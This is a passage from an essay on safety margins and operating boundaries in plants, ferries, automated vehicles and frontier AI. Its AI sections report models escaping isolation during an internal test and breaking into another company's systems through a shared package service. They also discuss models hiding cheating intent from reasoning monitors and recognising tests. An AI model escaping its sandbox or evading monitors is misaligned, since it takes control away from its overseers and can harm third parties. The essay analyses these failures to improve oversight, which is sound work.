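Prediction works best in a tightly coupled system, where the design determines what happens after people lose control. In a loosely coupled system, the outcome depends on local circumstances, as when a tank truck skids off a road.

Rasmussen and Svedung describe a petrochemical plant with both kinds of hazard. If a reactor overheats, operators can cut its energy supply. If that fails, automatic shutdown, safety valves and emergency cooling follow in a planned order. A flammable gas leak has no such planned sequence, because its effects depend on where the pipe broke, how big the hole is and what might ignite the gas. Managers can therefore protect people from the reactor by keeping its defences in working order, whatever might cause it to overheat. For leaks, they have to prevent causes such as corrosion and poor maintenance, and rely on the emergency services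 to deal with any leaks that still occur.

The same plant can become less predictable during a major overhaul, when crews switch off the usual defences. For these periods, Rasmussen and Svedung suggest that analysts design a hypothetical accident. The analyst picks a hazard and a possible victim, then works out which combination of errors and ordinary jobs would let the hazard harm the victim. Managers can then schedule those jobs for different days.

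The hazards on a building site change from day to day, so nobody in an office can list them all. Japanese companies developed "tool-box meetings", in which workers predict a job's dangers just before starting it.

### From approval to operating rule

A company usually commissions a predictive risk analysis to get permission to build. It has to estimate the total risk, which depends partly on how well people will run, maintain and manage a plant that does not exist yet. Rasmussen and Svedung cite a test in which several European institutes carried out such analyses independently. The results differed by orders of magnitude, mainly because the institutes had modelled human performance differently.

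Once the plant is running, its managers have an easier problem, because they can count skipped tests instead of predicting how often staff will skip them. They need the analysis for its list of assumptions, which becomes the specification for safe operation. If the analyst assumed that a backup pump works 99.7% of the time, someone at the plant must be responsible for keeping it that reliable.

This works only if the analyst has written down the assumptions, as Leveson also recommends. In industries that do not use predictive analysis, someone first has to extract them from standards and customary practice.

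### Twenty-eight hours a year

An invented example shows how to turn an unobservable risk into a checkable rule. A plant's cooling fails once in ten years, and the plant has two independent defences, either of which would prevent that failure from causing a major accident. Society accepts one such accident in a million years.

If each defence is unavailable for a fraction *q* of the time, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 × *q*² a year. Setting this equal to one in a million gives *q*² = 0.00001, so *q* is about 0.0032. Each defence may therefore be unavailable about 0.32% of the time, or 28 hours a year.

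Staff can check the limit by adding up the hours a defence is out of action, whereas they could not confirm a rate of one accident in a million years by waiting for accidents. The maintenance crew can also use the limit to decide how often to test. Suppose one defence is a valve that jams unnoticed about once in ten years. With monthly tests, it stays jammed for an average of half a month each time, or about 36 hours a year. Testing every three weeks reduces this to 25 hours, which leaves two or three hours within the limit for repairs.

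| State of the two defences | Expected frequency of accidents |
|---|---|
| Each unavailable 28 hours a year | One in 1,000,000 years |
| One slips to 3% (11 days a year) | One in about 105,000 years |
| Both slip to 3% | One in about 11,000 years |
| Each unavailable 28 hours a year, plus one hour when both are off together | One in about 80,000 years |

If one defence is down 3% of the time, or about 11 days a year, the risk rises roughly tenfold. Surprisingly, one hour of shared downtime a year (last row) raises the risk slightly more.

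The reason is that the calculation multiplies the two fractions, which is valid only if the defences fail independently. Independent defences that are each off for 28 hours a year would be off together for only about five minutes a year. Anything that disables both at once can easily last longer than that. A technician might calibrate both sensors wrongly on the same afternoon, or a power cut might stop the cooling and the backup pump together. A third defence helps very little if it relies on the same power supply.

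Rasmussen and Svedung recommend looking for such causes by location, because people doing unrelated work nearby can interfere with a safety system. Their examples include welding equipment, a cable that somebody unplugs to use a vacuum cleaner, and a flood from the drains on the floor above. The plant therefore needs a written rule for each defence and another for the pair, such as a ban on working on both in the same week.

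### Where an automated vehicle may drive

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is its nearest equivalent of a design envelope. It consists of the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers designed the vehicle to drive itself. Public roads are loosely coupled, and nobody can predict everything that might happen on them. Excluding snow, high speeds or complicated junctions leaves the makers with a smaller set of situations, which they have a better chance of analysing.

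A single number rarely describes such a boundary. The invented test car from the STPA example needs 42 metres to stop from 45 mph on a dry road. If rain reduces its maximum braking from 7 to 4 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance only from about 37 mph or less. A 45 mph limit is therefore safe only if the rule also includes an instruction for wet roads. A rule such as "not in heavy rain" would be worse, because people could disagree about what counts as heavy. Engineers could instead set a speed limit for each level of grip the car measures.

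By Rasmussen's tests, Uber's boundary in Tempe was not explicit, because no rule kept the cars off roads where people crossed outside crosswalks. The operators knew that people did this, but they could not tell from it that the software was unable to handle such crossings. On Uber's later test loop in Pittsburgh, which had a low speed limit, anyone in the car could check whether it was within the boundary.

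The driver of a supervised car needs to know the boundary of safe operation, and a warning deep in the owner's manual is unlikely to be enough. There is no driver to warn in a driverless car, so its software must detect that conditions have changed and bring the car to a safe stop.

### What a safety case leaves out

A system's safety case also has a boundary, which is the scope in which it holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists this scope as one of the four parts of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments that the system meets them, and evidence for those arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties the claim of safety to a particular context.

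People can easily use an AI model outside the scope without noticing. Developers of a fairly weak model can argue that tests show it cannot cause a catastrophe. But if they tested the model offline, the argument no longer holds once somebody connects it to the internet, even though the model has not changed. Developers of a more capable model have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Both arguments depend even more on the setting.

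OpenAI wants such documents for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

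OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a safety review before staff start using a research model, and another before the model is released. The table is based on an account by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions.

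| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation, monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, the company's source code | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| Release | A far wider range of users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

The boundary is clearest at the research stage, when models are not allowed internet access. This rule is explicit, researchers know it, and engineers can test whether it holds. OpenAI tests it by having its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. The boundary is harder to state once staff start using a model, because the model is then allowed to use the internet but must not send confidential data to the wrong place. Whether a message breaks that rule depends on what it contains and who receives it.

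Shared causes are as much of a problem here as in the plant. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models used a single service, which supplied software packages, to get around two separations: they exchanged messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, and they reached the internet. After another model escaped in September through a badly configured address system, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and added blocks in two independent layers.

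Alignment and monitoring may also fail together. OpenAI's monitors detect cheating more easily when a model writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. If training gave a model bad aims and also taught it to leave them out of its reasoning, both protections would weaken at once. A developer who multiplied the two failure rates would then underestimate the risk, perhaps by a lot.

### Capability thresholds

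AI companies' safety frameworks also set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind in 2025. A model may cross a threshold safely if the protections are ready, so a threshold is not quite a boundary of acceptable performance. A model crosses that boundary when its capabilities are high and its protections are weak.

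The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

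In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

This threshold is explicit enough for experts to debate, which makes it better than a promise to be careful. It is much less precise than 28 hours a year, because two testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and which are "well-protected". "Sufficiently minimised" is vaguer still, and it describes the half of the boundary that the company controls. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, so the people who could cross the boundary know about it. But in August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,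 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework just as Astra approached the threshold. The company had good reasons to revise it after the breach, but staff cannot easily keep to a limit that is changing as they reach it.

The scope of the rules matters too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, applies to released models. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Yet OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the July breach.

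Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes as the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's research as a whole and the second concerns a single model.

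"Double" is hard to measure because somebody has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, and nobody can observe that. Keeping up with the rules is also difficult. Anthropic lists three versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so an engineer who had learned the rules in spring might have been working to an old boundary by summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

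A threshold that one company sets for itself does not protect anyone from its competitors' systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety. OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has not said where the threshold would lie or how a model would pass the check. The proposal therefore does not yet meet the first of Rasmussen's tests.

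### When nobody knows where the boundary is

This assumes that somebody can find the boundary before crossing it, which may be impossible for a learned, general-purpose AI system. Engineers can calculate when a reactor will overheat, but a learned model has no designed rules from which they could calculate its limits. Testing does not fully make up for this, because watching a model in the laboratory is unlikely to show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

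The boundary also moves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. A new model can also make old measurements obsolete. Among the limitations of its own analysis, Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale, and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test and still be unsafe.

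If so, developers may learn where the boundary was only after crossing it. OpenAI had controls in place in July, but the company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents were "able to move beyond the intended boundaries."

Rasmussen's classification makes the objection stronger, because none of his three strategies fits an advanced AI system. He recommended predictive analysis for very large accidents because the systems that could cause them, such as reactors, had well-defined hazards and were tightly coupled. An advanced AI system might also cause a very large accident, but its hazards are as varied as those of a building site, and how an accident unfolds depends on circumstances. For hazards like that, he relied on statistics from past accidents, but nobody would accept learning about catastrophes that way.

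Developers can release a model in stages, so that if it crosses an unknown boundary, it does so while few people depend on it and other defences are in place. This worked badly in July, when the damage reached another company, but fairly well in September, when monitoring detected the escaped model within 15 minutes and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later.

Staged release is also much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If a model completes 10,000 trial tasks without a serious breach, the true rate could still be as high as one in 3,300, with 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would mean up to about 300 breaches daily. This estimate also assumes that the trial tasks resemble the real ones.

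Another answer is to act before the evidence is conclusive. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "High" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. Anthropic's decision to count expected future models follows the same principle. This is sensible where the boundary is uncertain, and it lets a company act without waiting for a failure. But it also creates the kind of wide, poorly understood margin that Rasmussen expected people to use up under pressure. A manager who wants to relax the limit can truthfully say that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous.

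Risk modelling could make such limits easier to defend. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is only an input. The analyst still has to trace each step from the model's ability to the harm, estimate how likely each step is, and allow for steps that depend on each other. They suggest that developers do this work, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with a risk level set in advance. This would replace "sufficiently minimised" with a standard closer to the plant's one accident in a million years.

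But the numbers would be far less reliable than the plant's. European institutes disagreed by orders of magnitude about industrial risks, and experts on AI will probably disagree at least as much. Developers could still use the model to find which assumptions matter most, and they can check some of those directly.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine such estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events, and they doubt that opaque AI models can provide those guarantees. However, a developer can get closer to a guarantee by restricting the equipment around the model. Nobody can calculate what a new model would do with internet access, but engineers can build a computing cluster with no internet connection and check that it has none. The objection is therefore much weaker against limits on what a model can access than against limits on what it can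 do. Limits on access are most useful during research, because customers want a model that can use their files and the internet. Once a company gives it that access, the company has to rely much more on tests of behaviour.

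## Measuring the remaining margin and showing it to those who decide

A written boundary is of little use to people who cannot tell how close they are to it. Rasmussen and Svedung therefore want managers to watch the margin rather than the accident record. They argue that most recent major accidents happened to organisations already operating outside their design envelope.

In the invented plant with two defences, a major accident became about 90 times as likely when the downtime of each defence rose from 28 hours to 11 days a year. Even then, the plant would have a better than 99.9% chance of going ten years without one. Anyone reading the maintenance log would see the extra downtime within months.

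Rasmussen and Svedung also wanted a figure for safety because managers already have figures for cost and quality. Without one, a manager deciding how far to cut maintenance can see the saving but not the lost protection. A good production record can't replace a safety figure, because a crew that bypasses an oversensitive alarm that keeps shutting the plant down improves production but may remove a defence.

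### Five questions for each decision-maker

Rasmussen and Svedung list questions for checking whether the people on an ActorMap can control the hazard. The table turns these questions into an audit that an interviewer could use at any level, from the control room to the boardroom. The signs of failure in the table are suggestions.

| Topic | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Which safety limit applies to your work? | The person knows the production target but not the limit, or a colleague gives a different limit |
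| Status information | How close are you to the limit today, and how do you know? | "We haven't had an accident" |
| Capability | What would you do if you got too close, and how long would it take? | The person can't name an action, or needs approval that takes longer than the danger allows |
| Awareness | What reminds you of the limit on a busy day? | The limit appears only in a manual or a separate safety report |
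| Priorities | When did you last delay work for safety, and what happened? | Nobody can remember doing so, or the person who did got into trouble |

Objectives and status information have to be in the same terms. If the plant's limit is 28 hours of downtime and the log records only the number of repairs, the crew cannot compare the two.

At Zeebrugge, the status information was false. The law required a ferry's captain to know its draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) and record it before sailing. The captain told the court that nobody read the draught in routine service. The official log contained made-up figures that ignored the ballast water. Another captain had suggested automatic draught recorders with a display in the wheelhouse, but the director who received the memo did not answer.

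Decision makers can be unaware of a risk even when the information they receive is accurate. Rasmussen and Svedung cite Andrew Hopkins's study of an explosion at the Moura coal mine in Australia, which was under pressure to supply a new power station from a fixed date. Managers trusted their own experience most, then what people told them, and written information least. They paid little attention to their deputies' written reports because they expected to hear about anything important in person. An auditor who checked only that the deputies were writing reports would have missed the problem.

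Setting priorities is difficult because the people who decide plan over much shorter periods than the expected time between major accidents. Managers answer to shareholders for the year's results, and a young chief executive may plan a career only a few years ahead. The safety target may be no more than one major accident in 10,000 to 100,000 years. A manager can therefore reduce the safety margin and very probably leave before an accident happens.

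### "Live" risk analysis

One person's actions can shrink another person's margin. The ferry at Zeebrugge was about 250 tons heavier than its builders had estimated, and its freight vehicles were overloaded by about 13% on average. Officers said they kept their speed down when the bow was low, to keep water from coming over it. On the day of the accident, the captain accelerated to 18 knots, and later tests showed how high the bow wave rose at that speed. The safe speed depended on the load, the ballast and the doors, and the captain did not have reliable information about any of them.

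Rasmussen and Svedung's ideal was a "live" risk analysis, in which a computer would repeat the predictive analysis with current data and show each decision-maker the remaining margin. On the ferry, such a system could have calculated a maximum speed from the draught, the cargo weight and the position of the doors. That speed would have been zero while the doors were open.

In the plant with two defences, switching off one for repair raises the risk during that time to about 300 times the yearly average. If a second crew then switches off the other defence, the risk rises to 100,000 times the average. Each crew may be within its own 28-hour limit, so neither would learn this from its own log. A live analysis would show the second crew this risk before it started work.

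But a live analysis needs honest data. A computer that received the ferry's made-up draughts would have calculated a precise and dangerous speed.

### Drawing the limit into the everyday display

Rasmussen and Svedung thought a busy manager was unlikely to consult a separate risk-management tool, so they wanted the limits to appear on the screens people already use for their work. One way to do this is ecological interface design, which Rasmussen developed with the engineer Kim Vicente.

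A conventional control panel has one indicator for each sensor. Experienced operators learn to act on a few convenient readings, which usually works but can mislead them when something else has changed. An ecological display combines the readings into a picture of how the process works, with its current state, target and limits, so that the convenient cue includes everything that matters for the decision.

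For example, a conventional screen might show the remote operator of a delivery robot the robot's speed and the speed and distance of an approaching car. The operator has to work out whether the robot can cross in time. An ecological screen could shade the part of the road from which an approaching car would reach the robot before the robot got across. If a worn motor slowed the robot, the shaded area would grow, and the operator would see the smaller margin without knowing about the motor.

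Rasmussen and Svedung warn against basing such a display on what its users ask for. People who do a job every day may forget relationships that matter only when something unusual happens, so the display has to represent how the system works. Users are still worth consulting, because they know which readings they rely on and which screens they ignore.

In *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design on skill acquisition* (1996), Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had volunteers run a simulated heating and water system for six months. Some used an ecological display, and the others a conventional diagram of the pipes and valves. The two groups were about equally fast on average, but people with the conventional diagram occasionally took up to twice as long. This fits the theory that ecological displays help most when a familiar routine stops working. But only a handful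 of people took part, and the system followed known physical laws. Rasmussen and Svedung acknowledged that similar displays for managers, who control budgets and staffing, were still a research problem.

### Telling warehouse staff about their mistakes

The detailed field study in Rasmussen and Svedung's book tested a simpler kind of feedback in a company warehouse that stored and delivered dangerous goods. About 20 goods handlers, working in two shifts, dealt with 40,000 tonnes a year. They drove small electric trucks between the racks, picked items from a printed list and stacked them on pallets.

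The researchers first gave ten handlers the same list of about 30 products and asked each to mark the order in which they would collect the items. No two chose the same order, so most of them would have broken a procedure that prescribed a single one. Some planned the shortest route and rebuilt the pile afterwards, while others drove further to put the heavy goods at the bottom from the start.

The researchers then studied eight months of customer complaints about three kinds of mistake: the wrong article, the wrong quantity, and a missing article. Each kind led to between 50 and 62 complaints, or very roughly one for every 2,500 to 3,000 lines on the order lists. In 46% of the wrong-article cases, the handler had stopped one place away from the right one. Handlers were about twice as likely to pick the wrong quantity when the item was on the bottom line of a page.

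Experienced handlers made more mistakes than newer ones. Rasmussen and Svedung think that experts work faster and accept more slips because they can usually correct them. In the warehouse they often couldn't, because a handler who had picked the wrong tin got no sign of it before the pallet left.

The company had collected complaints for years without analysing them or telling the handlers. From September, supervisors regularly told each handler the number and type of complaints about their deliveries. Complaints seemed to fall for five months, then rose again in March, when the warehouse was much busier. Relative to the number of order lines, wrong-article mistakes fell steadily over the eight months. Wrong numbers and missing articles still increased in busy periods, probably because the shelves ran out more often and handlers had to wait for a new pallet.

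The difference between the kinds of mistake is plausible, because a handler can check a label more carefully but can't stop a shelf from running out. The evidence that feedback caused the improvement is weak. The published figures start in the month the routine began, so there is no earlier period to compare them with, and there was no comparison warehouse without feedback. Each kind of mistake averaged about seven a month, so chance alone would often move the monthly count by two or three.

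The feedback also arrived long after the mistake. A scanner that beeped when the handler was at the wrong shelf would let them correct the mistake at once, which is closer to what Rasmussen and Svedung wanted for safety limits.

### Why crash counts come too late

Measuring the safety of automated vehicles by its outcomes can take a long time. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a company's cars had the same rate, the chance of driving *n* million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−*n*/100), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. The company would therefore need to drive about that far without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per 100 million miles.

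A test fleet of 100 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years to cover 300 million miles. With one fatal crash along the way, the company would need about 474 million miles instead, and with two, about 630 million. Strictly speaking, engineers who make a major change to the software have to start again, because different software drove the earlier miles.

Waymo (2026) reported 270 million driverless miles on 24 September. At over four million miles a week, its fleet has probably passed 300 million since. Less serious crashes are more common, so they allow a meaningful comparison much sooner. Dow (2026), in *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. The 841 in the title is an estimate of crashes avoided, and Waymo assumes that each would have injured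 at least one person.

The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Its researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

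| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to the police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 million | Serious injury or death | 94% fewer |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 270 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. The IIHS study and Waymo's own analysis both adjust for the many unreported human crashes, and they reach similar results for injuries. But both depend on Waymo's mileage figures. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

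However, the results cannot serve as a warning system. The IIHS published its study in July 2026, about 19 months after the period it covered. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge the severity of each crash from written reports. They could not calculate rates for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS concluded that the federal data is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

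Crash rates can also hide a lost margin. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin hurt nobody, so the incident did not affect the injury figures. A fleet that did this every day could still have an excellent injury record until a child stepped in front of one of its cars.

### Indicators that fail before anyone crashes

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants companies to monitor the claims in their safety cases. UL 4600, first published in 2020 as a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to do this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator pairs a measurement with a threshold for a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or in serious doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

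Suppose the invented company from the STPA example now runs its cars without operators. In its safety case, the company claims that its cars brake too late in at most one in 10,000 encounters with a person in their path. The fleet has 5,000 such encounters a month. Most late braking does no harm, because the person steps back or the car swerves, but one case in 100 ends in a collision. An update then makes late braking ten times as common.

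| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of late braking | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected late braking per month | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average time between collisions | About 17 years | 20 months |
| Chance of a collision in a given month | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance of at least three cases of late braking in a given month | 1.4% | 88% |

If the company sets its threshold at three cases of late braking a month, it has an 88% chance of detecting the problem in the first month. If it counted only collisions, it would have a 5% chance of seeing one in that month, and might then dismiss it as bad luck.

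The indicator works only if the company finds the cases of late braking. Software that never recognises a person can't record that it braked too late for that person. Engineers therefore need another way to find missed encounters, such as having people review a random sample of recordings or running slower, more accurate software on the recordings afterwards.

Monthly indicators are too slow for hazards that change within seconds, but the car's software can estimate the car's margin while driving. This is called run-time risk monitoring, and it comes close to Rasmussen and Svedung's live analysis. At 45 mph on a dry road, the company's car needs 42 metres to stop. With a clear view of 65 metres, its margin is 23 metres. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 58 metres to stop and the margin falls to 7 metres. A monitor that keeps the margin at 20 metres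 would slow the car to about 39 mph on the wet road.

A monitor that uses the car's perception software makes the same mistakes as the car. In Tempe, such a monitor would have reported a large margin for most of the last six seconds, because the software predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. A separate sensor that detects any large object ahead, without classifying it, would be a better basis for the monitor.

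### Incident reports about AI

For advanced AI, governments have started with incident reports. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the reporting rules and find that they differ on whether an event that hurts nobody counts as an incident.

| Law | Events without harm | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally not covered | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
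| California's SB 53 | Covered if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York has adopted California's definition, which goes further than the European one but still leaves out many events that would reveal a shrinking margin. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped through a badly configured network without deceiving or injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it under this definition.

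Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. They also found no agreement on when an incident begins and ends, or on whether the same failure in many copies of a model counts as one incident or many. A government comparing yearly totals could therefore conclude that safety had changed when only the counting method had.

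Automated monitoring also misses some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Users may be the only ones who notice some failures, so companies need to give them an easy way to report problems.

Many reports also contain too little information to explain what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases rely mainly on public information, which rarely includes an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading a web page with hidden instructions, the agent may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or a security filter may have failed to remove them. The first problem calls for different training and the second for a better filter,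 but the leaked data alone would not show which one occurred.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and to give investigators access on request. They don't propose publishing everything, because the records can contain private information about users.

Even complete incident reports would only describe failures that had already happened. A developer could measure the margin by testing its protections directly. For example, it could hide 200 records of known misbehaviour among its agents' logs each month and count how many its monitor flags. If the developer claims in its safety case that the monitor catches 95%, the monitor should flag about 190. If that claim were true, a result below 180 would happen only about one month in a thousand, so it would be a good reason to restrict the agents until engineers find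 the cause.

Tests of this kind matter more if frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A drop in alarms may then mean that the models behave better or that the monitor misses more. The planted records help to tell these apart, although they contain only kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of.

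### How people game or ignore indicators

People can improve an indicator without improving safety. If the test-car company rewards engineers for reducing late braking, they may make the cars brake hard for shadows, which endangers the drivers behind. The company can guard against this by also counting unnecessary hard braking. It should track the number of recorded encounters too, because a car that recognises fewer people will record fewer cases of late braking.

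A new definition can have the same effect without any bad intent. Until the federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The higher reporting threshold makes it easier to compare the cars with human drivers, but it also lowers the number of reported crashes even if the cars are no safer.

An AI system may itself learn to satisfy the indicator. Ezell and colleagues describe research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Strong penalties of this kind can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. A developer who wants to use written reasoning as a warning sign therefore has reason not to reward or penalise the model for what that reasoning contains.

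Managers can also ignore an accurate warning. Before the Zeebrugge accident, captains repeatedly complained that their ferries were carrying 40 to 250 too many passengers. One pointed out that the captain could be fined £50,000. The company's replies discussed only why the count might be wrong, and the court found that the director "made no proper effort to solve the problem".

People ignore some warnings because they get too many of them. In the test-car example, the indicator gives a false alarm in 1.4% of months when nothing is wrong. A company with 100 such indicators would get about 17 false alarms a year, and its managers might soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the threshold from three cases to four would reduce this to about two a year, but the chance of detecting the bad update in the first month would fall from 88% to 73%. The company should choose the threshold and decide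 how it will respond to an alarm before the first one arrives, because a manager who is already behind schedule has a strong reason to decide that the threshold was too low.

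## Countering the pressure toward the boundary in companies that build AI

A manager who can see the margin shrinking still has to resist the pressures causing this. Rasmussen considered several ways to do this and had doubts about the most popular one.

### Campaigns, line managers and protected budgets

Safety campaigns work only while they last, as the toy example of drift showed. Rasmussen expected further progress to come from changing what shapes behaviour in a particular workplace. Rasmussen and Svedung were more critical of efforts to build a general "safety culture" that didn't address a particular hazard, which they compared to crying wolf. A sign warning workers to clip on because a rail is missing is harder to ignore than one that reads "safety first". They also expected competition to cancel out the effects of these general efforts.

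Rasmussen wanted line managers, the people who run production, to manage risk as well. A plant manager has to control quality, cost and safety together because a change to one affects the others. For example, a cheaper seal saves money but may fail sooner. Quality and safety requirements limit how far the manager can cut costs, so someone who sets budgets without seeing those limits will sometimes cut too far. Rasmussen thought the traditional, separate safety department was becoming obsolete and would merge into line management.

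Line managers also need money and time to maintain the protections. One way to defend a maintenance budget is to derive it from the safety limit. In the invented plant with two defences, each defence could be out of action for at most 28 hours a year, and the crew had to test a valve every three weeks to stay within that limit. At €2,000 a test, a year of testing costs about €35,000. A manager who switches to monthly tests saves about €11,000, but the valve is then jammed for an average of 36 hours a year. If the budget shows both the saving and the hours, anyone who approves the saving also approves exceeding the limit.

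Organizations can take time from safety work as easily as money. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) describes how the US Navy left safety-critical work out of an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* so that it could return to Cold War service sooner. The submarine sank in 1968. The cause is still disputed, so the case is better evidence of the pressure to save time than of its consequences.

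### Regulation by objectives

Governments can counter the pressure toward the boundary from outside the company, but Rasmussen estimated that detailed rules took six to ten years to write. Regulators who began drafting an AI rule six years ago would have started about two years before ChatGPT was released.

Rasmussen saw a trend toward laws that state an objective and let each company work out how to meet it. His main example was the "general duty clause" in American workplace law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm people. Under such laws, people who know the machinery write the detailed rules and can change them when the machinery changes. Rasmussen regarded this as closed-loop control, because the regulator sets the target and checks the result.

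Rasmussen and Svedung list several assumptions behind this approach, which they took from the legal scholar Michael Baram:

- Companies will use their freedom to develop detailed methods.
- These methods will match the best practice in the industry.
- The methods will fit the company's production and profit goals.
- Companies will accept them because no outsider imposed them.

The assumption about profit is the least safe, since the whole difficulty is that profit and safety sometimes conflict.

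The approach also had side effects. Companies were unsure what would satisfy the regulator, so many wrote detailed internal rules and ended up with more than before. Governments made companies document how they complied and disclose this to officials and people at risk, such as workers and neighbours. Some companies responded by hiring lawyers and public relations staff. Rasmussen and Svedung thought fear of lawsuits was distorting how companies spent their safety money.

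Governments also raised the penalties, sometimes making them criminal, for companies that broke the law because they had no good internal system for preventing violations. These penalties give managers a reason to maintain such a system before anything goes wrong, but they only work if the regulator can tell whether a system is good or merely well documented. This is especially hard in AI because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them.

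### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, are strong evidence against leaving safety to the people who run production. Because Boeing modified an existing aircraft, it could have the MAX certified as a variant of the 737, which spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the design, but Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work.

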